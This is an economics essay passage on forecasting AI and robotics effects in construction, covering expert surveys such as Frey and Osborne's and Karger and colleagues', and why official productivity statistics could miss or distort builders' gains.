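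The ratings also help explain why roofers' estimated risk of automation was so high. On average, high-risk occupations needed more manual dexterity than low-risk ones (36 against 22) and more work in cramped spaces (31 against 19), but much less originality and negotiation. Roofers seldom negotiate or invent anything, so their work looked easy to automate. Yet in the same paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that engineers were unlikely to fully solve robots' problems with perception and handling within a decade or two. They expected construction to avoid these problems by using prefabrication to move work into factories.

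### Thirteen years later

Prefabrication has not had that effect in the United States, where it accounts for only about 5 percent of new homes. Frey and Osborne also expected cheap general-purpose robots to make robot sales grow faster, citing Baxter, a $22,000 machine that workers could teach by moving its arms. Its maker, Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks co-founded, closed in 2018.

American employers have more home carers, truck drivers and construction labourers now than in 2013. Some of the construction growth was a recovery from the slump after 2007. Unemployment across the economy was about 4 percent in early 2025, so there has been no sign of mass job losses.

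This record does not refute Frey and Osborne, because they estimated what machines could do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", not how many jobs would disappear. Their estimate left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and the second decade runs until 2033. Employment is also an indirect test of whether machines can do a job. If a machine takes over half of a trade's tasks and the service becomes cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment in the trade keeps growing.

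Frey and Osborne suggested reading their probabilities as a rough timeline, so the order in which they expected jobs to be automated can be checked. They were right to put taxi drivers early, though Waymo still serves only 14 cities. But they gave software developers a 4 percent chance of automation and mathematicians 5 percent, and AI now does much of the work in both fields. People still do almost all roofing by hand, though Frey and Osborne rated it far more likely to be automated.

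The later ratings by Eloundou and colleagues nearly reverse Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs. But the later ratings covered only language software, whereas Frey and Osborne asked about any computer-controlled equipment, so both ratings of a roofer could be right. If a forecaster uses either list to estimate productivity in construction, the choice of list largely determines the result.

### From some dishwashers to any home

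In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of specific quantities by specific dates, so their accuracy can be checked. The team came mainly from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

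Respondents judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. The table shows how each scenario describes machines in the physical world and the average probability economists gave that scenario.

| Scenario | Homes | Factories and roads | Economists' probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Robots make coffee and handle the dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do repetitive, precise tasks; no car can drive everywhere | 38.6 |
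| Moderate | Robots do the same chores in any US home, as fast as most people and without help | Robots switch tasks without much reprogramming; robotaxis go wherever people can drive | 47.4 |
| Rapid | Robots work in any home in the world, and fix plumbing problems that come up during the dishes | Robots do the full range of tasks in advanced factories; robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers | 14.0 |

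None of the scenarios mentions a building site, and the plumbing repair is the closest any of them comes to a building trade.

The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by about 2.5 percent a year to 2030. For the five years to 2050, economists still expected 2.5 percent, or 3.5 percent if AI progress is rapid. AI experts expected 5.3 percent in the rapid case. Economists were much less certain about the rapid case, with a median 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. No group's median came near the explosive growth that some theorists predict. In their written reasons, economists pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), adds that factories for robots take years to build.

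Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take a survey that required about eight hours, and 147 (3 percent) finished it, so the results reflect the views of people willing to spend that long. They reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which changed the results little, but reweighting cannot correct for differences they did not measure. They also suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical figures they were shown.

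### One label for software and robots

Each scenario combines research, coding, writing and robotics, and respondents had to choose the best overall match. No scenario fits someone who expects highly capable software but clumsy robots by 2030. That combination matters most for construction, because it would speed up office work but change little on site.

An invented example shows what gets lost. Suppose growth would be 2 percent without much AI progress, powerful software would add 1 point, and capable robots would add R points. If a share q of respondents imagine capable robots when they read "rapid progress", their average forecast is:

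2 + 1 + q × R

An average of 3.5 percent means that q × R is 0.5, where q is the share of respondents who imagine capable robots and R is the number of percentage points they expect those robots to add. Everyone may imagine capable robots and expect them to add half a point, or only a quarter of respondents may imagine them and expect them to add 2 points. The average is the same in both cases, although respondents in the first case think robots hardly matter, while those who imagine robots in the second think they matter more than software.

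Karger and colleagues acknowledge the bundling and report that respondents who departed from the scenario texts most often assumed faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. The 3.5 percent figure may therefore be based, at least in part, on robots that are less capable than the scenario says.

The employment forecasts are just as hard to interpret. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists expected the share of the labour force in skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13 percent in 2025 to 8 percent in 2050, and the share in care and services to rise from 46 to 57 percent. They seem to expect machines to replace people in trades and factories but not in care. But the trades and industrial category combines bricklayers with assembly-line workers, whose jobs are much easier to automate.

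Economists also ranked occupations by how much they expected employment to change between 2025 and 2030. Personal care workers came near the top and assemblers near the bottom. The ranking barely changed when economists assumed rapid AI progress, even though robots outperform people at household chores in that scenario. Economists may doubt that families want a robot carer, or they may think robots arriving by 2030 would come too late to affect jobs that year.

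The survey by Karger and colleagues also left out the cost of the robot itself. It counted a capability as achieved if an AI system could do the task reliably and the computing cost was no more than a professional's pay for the same time. That is a sensible test for software, but a robot could pass it and still be too expensive for any builder to buy.

### What economists disagree about

Economists might disagree about growth because they expect different amounts of AI progress, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. To separate these explanations, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios, pooled all the distributions and split the total variance into four parts.

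| Source of variation in economists' GDP forecasts | 2030 (%) | 2050 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7 | 75.3 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Disagreement about economic effects is roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about AI progress. Karger and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, who concluded that forecasters mostly disagree about AI progress. Most of the variation, though, comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, not from disagreement between them.

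The scenarios account for little of the variance in the survey because the economists expected growth to differ little between them. They gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance and thought it would raise growth by about 1 point, which creates a variance of 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ≈ 0.12, or about 5 percent of the total of 2.2. If they had expected rapid progress to add 5 points, the scenarios would have created a variance of 3.0, more than the total in the actual survey. The result depends on these economists' beliefs, and a group that took an industrial explosion seriously could disagree mainly about how fast the technology will progress.

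Bundling also weakens the result. If one economist reads "rapid" as including robots that can fix pipes and another ignores the robots, their growth forecasts will differ because they imagine different machines, but the calculation counts that as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small because respondents who departed from the text mostly did so in the same direction. That is reasonable for GDP as a whole, but in construction, where nearly everything depends on the robots, the split between disagreement about technology and disagreement about economics could look quite different.

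### A milestone without physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes. Its best-known result is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

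The panel's definition of AGI covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. In each of those occupations, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet this definition without being able to do any physical work, so the panel's 2050 date is not a forecast of when machines will replace builders.

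The panel has probably been too cautious about software. In spring 2026 the institute asked its experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 at the start of the survey. Before the survey closed, the testing group METR had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

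Forecasters expected robots and driverless taxis too early, so a forecaster can't correct for expert bias by shifting every date the same way. Moving all the dates earlier would fit the recent record in software, where progress came sooner than experts predicted, but it would have made the 1980s robot forecasts even worse.

### What to ask about robots

The panel has also answered questions about robotics and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, about the rise of autonomous vehicles. In a separate question, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that, by the end of 2030, a single commercially available household robot will do at least four of five chores as well as the median person and succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The chores are filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry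 from hamper to wardrobe, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming.

This question is much better than the scenarios because it covers only robots and sets a reliability standard. Figure's robots completed 56 percent of their trials in unfamiliar homes in September 2026, so they would have to improve a lot in four years to meet it. But the question sets no maximum price or minimum speed, and it covers only homes. A robot that unloads groceries might still be unable to carry plasterboard up an unfinished staircase.

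The wording of a question can also change what an answer means. An early version of the panel's scenario question asked respondents to estimate what share of panelists would choose each scenario. Someone certain that moderate progress would fit best, but who expected three in ten panelists to disagree, might answer 70 percent, which could be misread as a 70 percent probability. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader pointed out this kind of error and the institute revised its report. Karger and colleagues asked instead for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice.

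A better survey for physical work would name a task and a place, such as hanging plasterboard in an occupied house. It would ask when a robot will be able to do that task at a stated speed and failure rate, and at a full hourly cost, including the machine, transport, supervision and repairs, below a worker's. It could separately ask what share of such work robots will do in 2030, 2035 and 2040, since a robot can meet the standard long before many builders buy one.

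Economists could also forecast growth under each of the four combinations of fast or slow progress in software and fast or slow progress in robots. In the invented example, respondents would expect 3 percent with good software alone and 3 + R percent with good robots as well, so the difference between the two forecasts would be R. Economists could give the same four forecasts for construction and for care.

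Expert surveys should include some questions that can be checked within a year or two, such as how many hours rental firms will bill for construction robots in 2028. Researchers could then score forecasts by roboticists, economists and superforecasters about the same physical tasks, and give more weight to the most accurate group's forecasts for 2050.

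## Would official statistics show it if AI made builders more productive?

If AI raised builders' productivity growth by 1 percentage point a year, economists might need decades to see it in official statistics, because some price indexes hide gains and construction's growth swings widely for other reasons. Most economists forecast productivity and will have to score their forecasts against these statistics. Researchers can score a forecast about rented robots by counting rental hours instead.

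### Half of the gain goes missing

Suppose labour makes up half of a builder's costs, and new software lets the builder do the same jobs with 20 percent less labour. Competition forces the builder to pass on the whole saving, so prices fall by 10 percent. Output per worker rises by 25 percent (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

Statisticians who deflate the builder's sales with an index of wages and material prices would record half of that gain. Spending has fallen by 10 percent, but wages and material prices have not changed, so recorded output also falls by 10 percent. Recorded output per worker rises by only 12.5 percent (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125).

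The error is worse for total factor productivity (TFP). The builder's total inputs also fell by 10 percent, so recorded output and inputs fell by the same proportion and recorded TFP did not change, although true TFP rose by 11 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026) explains that TFP equals the ratio of input prices to output prices. If statisticians use one price index for both, that ratio cannot change. The same is true of public services whose output they measure by cost.

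Whether the statistics miss the gain depends on what the builder charges. A builder who kept the old price would have the same sales with fewer workers, and statisticians would record the full 25 percent gain. The gain disappears from the figures only as the builder passes it on to customers through lower prices.

Statisticians partly use input-cost indexes to deflate home improvements, which are about a fifth of construction output, and utility and telephone works. These indexes cover about 23 percent of the sector's output. If every builder made the same gain, the sector's recorded rise would be about 22 percent instead of 25.

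Official statistics could also miss gains in the construction of offices, schools and factories. For most of these buildings, the bureau estimates changes in contractors' profit margins and in the prices of the labour and materials needed for a building of constant quality. If its cost estimators keep assuming the old number of hours, the index will miss the saving. These indexes and similar ones cover another 26 percent of output. If all of them missed gains as a wage index does, the recorded rise would be about 19 percent.

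Garcia and Molloy estimate that the past error from input-cost indexes was only 0.08 percentage points a year. That is a poor guide to the future, because the error grows with productivity gains and their estimate covers decades when productivity hardly grew.

Land causes a further problem in cities that issue few permits, where cheaper building would mostly raise the price of land. The Census Bureau would still count 84 percent of a house's sale price as the value of the building, so its house price index would not fall. Garcia and Molloy point out that this mistake cancels out for new houses, because the bureau makes the same assumption when it measures spending. The mistake would remain for home improvements and hotels, so their builders' price cuts would go unrecorded.

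### How many years would it take to be sure?

A gain also has to stand out from the yearly swings. Economists usually want a change to be at least two standard errors from zero, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of s percentage points, its average over n years has a standard error of s ÷ √n. A lasting rise of d points therefore becomes clear after:

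n = (2s ÷ d)² years

If s is 3 and d is 1, that takes 36 years. The formula assumes that a bad year permanently lowers the level of productivity. If each swing is instead a temporary error in the level, the formula becomes n = 2s ÷ d, which gives 6 years.

In real data, s varies widely. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Index of productivity (output per hour) in single-family and multifamily new housing*, yearly productivity growth in single-family building had a standard deviation of 10.6 points between 1987 and 2014, or 11.3 points with subcontractors' hours included. For the whole sector, the bureau's *Total Factor Productivity percent change for major industries* shows that TFP fell 4.3 percent in 2022 and 2.3 percent in 2023, rose 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell 1.0 percent in 2025, a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

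| Series | Standard deviation of yearly growth (points) | Years to detect a 1-point rise if swings last | If swings are temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 3 | 36 | 6 |
| TFP, all construction, 2022–25 | 2.3 | 21 | 5 |
| Output per hour, single-family building, 1987–2014 | 10.6 | 450 | 21 |
| The same, with subcontractors | 11.3 | 510 | 23 |

Homebuilding lies between the last two columns. Its output per hour fell four years in a row after 2005, then regained more than half the loss by 2013. The estimate of 2.3 points for the whole sector is weak, because it rests on four years and labour productivity may fluctuate more than TFP. In 2025 construction's labour productivity fell 2.8 percent, almost three times as much as its TFP.

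The size of the gain matters even more than the size of the swings. If the swings have a standard deviation of 3 points, a lasting rise of 3 points a year would be clear after four years. Under the OECD's more optimistic assumptions, construction would gain 3.6 percent over ten years. Confirming that gain would take about 280 years, or 17 if every swing were temporary, so the result would come too late to be useful.

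Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the old growth rate is known. If economists estimated it from an equal number of earlier years, they would need 72 years of data from before AI arrived and 72 from after, instead of 36 from after.

### Why the figures swing

Part of the trouble is that many builders do not answer the Census Bureau's survey. In 2021 the bureau had to estimate about 70 percent of private nonresidential construction spending, according to *Nonresidential construction spending is likely not as weak as it seems* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2023). When a project's manager does not reply, the bureau assumes a typical schedule and stops counting once spending reaches 101.5 percent of the original estimate. Between late 2019 and late 2022 the price index for these buildings rose by 33 percent, and 84 percent of contractors reported higher costs than they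 had expected. The bureau did not count overruns above 1.5 percent on projects whose managers did not reply.

The price index may also have overstated what builders paid, because many bought materials early or fixed prices in advance. In the published figures, real spending on these buildings fell by 23 percent between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2022. When Brandsaas and colleagues assumed that builders locked in all costs at the start of a project, the fall was 17 percent. Using models that predict spending from new projects and employment, they estimate that the published level was about 20 percent too low. They could not tell how much of that gap came from the cap on overruns.

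An error like this can later look like productivity growth. Once prices settle, the effect of early buying reverses, and recorded output rises about 8 percent as it moves from 23 percent below its old level to 17 percent below. Spread over three years, that would add roughly 2.5 points a year to the recorded growth of nonresidential building, even if no crew worked faster.

The bureau corrects its spending estimates as late replies arrive, and the corrections are large. Brandsaas and colleagues found that, over three years, a quarter of the estimates fell by more than 9 percent and a quarter rose by more than 10 percent.

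Careful estimates of construction productivity can differ by more than any likely gain from AI. Zarenski (2026), in *Construction Briefs Jan 2026 Data Update 2-2-26*, estimated that productivity fell by 6.4 percent in 2025, compared with an official estimate of 2.8 percent. Both estimates have labour rising by about 1 percent. But Zarenski, a construction analyst working from incomplete data, estimated that spending fell by 1.5 percent and prices rose by 4 percent, while the official figures show sales rising by 0.9 percent and prices by 2.7 percent.

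The AI boom also changes what builders put up. A data centre full of electrical and cooling equipment can absorb far more money per hour of site labour than a school. Suppose, with invented numbers, that builders produce $300 of output an hour on data centres and $150 on everything else. If data centres go from 2 to 5 percent of hours, the sector's productivity rises by about 3 percent. AI could therefore raise the official figure even if no builder used it. By Zarenski's count, developers cancelled 25 data-centre projects in 2025, four times as many as in 2024, so the effect could reverse.

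Official statistics may already overstate productivity growth in factory building. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) reports that output per hour in industrial building rose by 45.7 percent in 2023 and by another 16 percent in 2024. In 2023 output grew by almost half while hours grew by only 2.6 percent. The bureau leaves subcontractors' hours out of this series, so part of the jump may reflect more subcontracting. ENR's *Productivity Gains Found in New Data* puts subcontractors' share of hours in 2012 at 44.2 percent for single-family houses and 74.5 percent for apartments.

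Changes in immigration could push the figures the other way. Suppose undocumented immigrants whom the bureau misses work 10 of every 100 hours in construction, and half of them leave. If builders replace them with workers on the payroll, recorded hours rise from 90 to 95 while output stays the same. If nobody replaces them, recorded hours stay at 90 while output falls by about 5 percent. In both cases, measured productivity falls by about 5 percent. The bureau cites research that found such workers had little effect in the past, but that research would not cover a sudden change.

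### The dip before the rise

Economists also expect a new technology to distort productivity figures in a regular pattern called the J-curve. Syverson, who developed the idea with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, explains it in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation. Accountants record what a firm spends on training people and reorganising work around AI, but seldom what that spending creates.

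Suppose a building firm with 100 staff produces $10 million of value added a year. It takes five people off their usual jobs to rebuild its scheduling and purchasing around AI, and value added falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. If the five had built an office for the firm instead, statisticians would have counted it as output, but they do not count a better way of scheduling.

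Later the error reverses, and the statistics overstate TFP growth. Suppose the new system raises value added to $10.8 million with the same 100 staff. Statisticians see 8 percent more output from the same recorded inputs and count it all as TFP growth, although some of it is the return on the firm's earlier investment. Syverson reports that for other technologies the period of understatement could last well beyond a decade and the cumulative error could exceed 10 percent.

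The J-curve is probably shallower in construction. Early in the dip, measured growth is too low by roughly the yearly increase in unrecorded investment as a share of output. If that investment rose from zero to 1 percent of builders' output over five years, measured growth would be about 0.2 percentage points a year too low. Firms with profit margins of 1.6 percent, the average that Goolsbee and Syverson found, would struggle to spend much more.

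Syverson is right that slow measured growth would not prove that AI has no effect, but this means that flat measured productivity is consistent with forecasts of both large gains and none. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should therefore state in advance how much firms will spend on reorganising and when the dip will end.

### What the 2026 figures show so far

Measured productivity has already sped up in the American economy as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on November 5, reports that output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. But 2.2 percent is also the average since 1947, so the figures could reflect either a return to normal or an AI boom. The recent figures are also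 provisional. The bureau raised its estimate of annualised growth in the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, and it plans to revise its third-quarter estimate on December 8.

If AI were responsible, the sectors that use it most should have improved most. Syverson lists information, finance and professional services as the heaviest users, and mining, construction, and accommodation and food as the lightest. The bureau's 2025 figures closely fit this pattern.

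| US sector | AI adoption | Labour productivity growth, 2025 (%) | TFP growth, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | High | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Professional and technical services | High | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Finance and insurance | High | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Mining | Low | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Accommodation and food | Low | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Construction | Low | −2.8 | −1.0 |

The match is weak evidence, because construction and restaurants lagged long before anyone used AI. To account for this, Syverson measures how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. The contribution rose more in sectors that adopted more AI, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail doesn't fit the pattern, since its productivity growth sped up a lot while it used little AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong, though Syverson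 admits that dropping a sector after seeing the results is risky.

Construction shows how such comparisons can mislead. Its falling TFP took 0.15 points a year off private business TFP growth in 2019–22 but only 0.04 points in 2022–25. That 0.11-point improvement is not far below the 0.15 points from information and communication technology, and private business TFP growth rose by 0.25 points overall. Builders are among the lightest users of AI, so the improvement more likely came from the end of the bad years after 2020, including the period when Brandsaas and colleagues think statisticians undercounted building.

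CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck, argues that AI has little to do with the acceleration. Luck tested six measures of how exposed industries are to AI, and none predicted which industries sped up through 2024. Hours slowed most in industries that had kept more workers than they needed through 2021. Output per hour can rise when firms with surplus workers stop hiring, even if nobody works differently, but that gain would not continue.

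Luck also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which adjusts TFP for how hard firms work their existing staff and machines. Adjusted TFP grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Part of this gap arises because TFP also excludes gains from buying more equipment. Without the adjustment, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put private business TFP growth at 0.8 percent in 2025, when labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent. More than half of the gap between adjusted TFP and labour productivity growth therefore probably has nothing to do with how hard firms worked their staff.

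The industry tests stop at 2024, so they provide little evidence about the effects of agents that firms adopted later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) reports that output per hour rose in 2025 by 12.9 percent at software publishers and by 0.8 percent in car repair. It also ends the series for accounting and bookkeeping because the source data changed, so economists have lost a way to measure productivity in one of the office trades where AI's effects should appear early.

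### Measures closer to the site

Forecasters could avoid price indexes by counting the hours that crews need for a standard task, such as hanging 100 square metres of plasterboard. The count would fall as soon as crews got faster. But like the comparisons from contractors' guides, it would miss any new tasks that use up the hours saved on old ones. Garcia and Molloy add that safety measures can make the same task cost more.

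Floor area built per hour worked covers the whole building, provided the hours include subcontractors' work. But a simple house on flat ground and a house with four bathrooms on a steep slope can have the same floor area, so a shift towards houses that are better or harder to build would show up as falling productivity. The measure also fails for renovation, since replacing a kitchen adds no floor area.

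Researchers can instead price the same design every year, as Garcia and Molloy did for houses. Eriksen and Orlando did this for two types of apartment building between 2012 and 2020. The cost of building them rose by less than 2 percent a year, while the Census Bureau's price index for apartments rose by 5 percent. The gap may partly reflect improvements in buildings that the index missed, but Eriksen and Orlando also assumed that management and design stayed a fixed percentage of the cost. If those costs grew faster than the rest, their estimate of cost growth is too low. Pricing a fixed design would also miss the benefit if AI made it cheap to adapt each building to its plot.

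Bid prices come from real contracts, and state highway departments publish them for items such as a tonne of asphalt, so researchers could track the price of the same item for years. But bids also rise when contractors are busy or fuel is expensive, and a contractor may bid low on one item and recover the money on another. A fall in bids during a slump would not be evidence that AI had made builders more productive.

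Comparing sites that use a new tool with similar sites that do not would avoid most of these problems, because prices, rules and the business cycle affect both groups. Suppose the hours for a standard task vary between sites with a standard deviation of 30 percent. To detect a saving of 5 percent at two standard errors, researchers would need N sites in each group, where:

2 × 30 × √(2 ÷ N) = 5, so N = 288

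A trial on about 600 sites could therefore show in one season whether the tool makes builders more productive, which national figures might not reveal for decades. Researchers would have to choose at random which sites get the tool, since the best-run firms tend to try new tools first. They would also need to count the hours spent delivering, setting up and correcting the machine. To estimate the effect on the whole sector, they would need to know how many builders use the tool.
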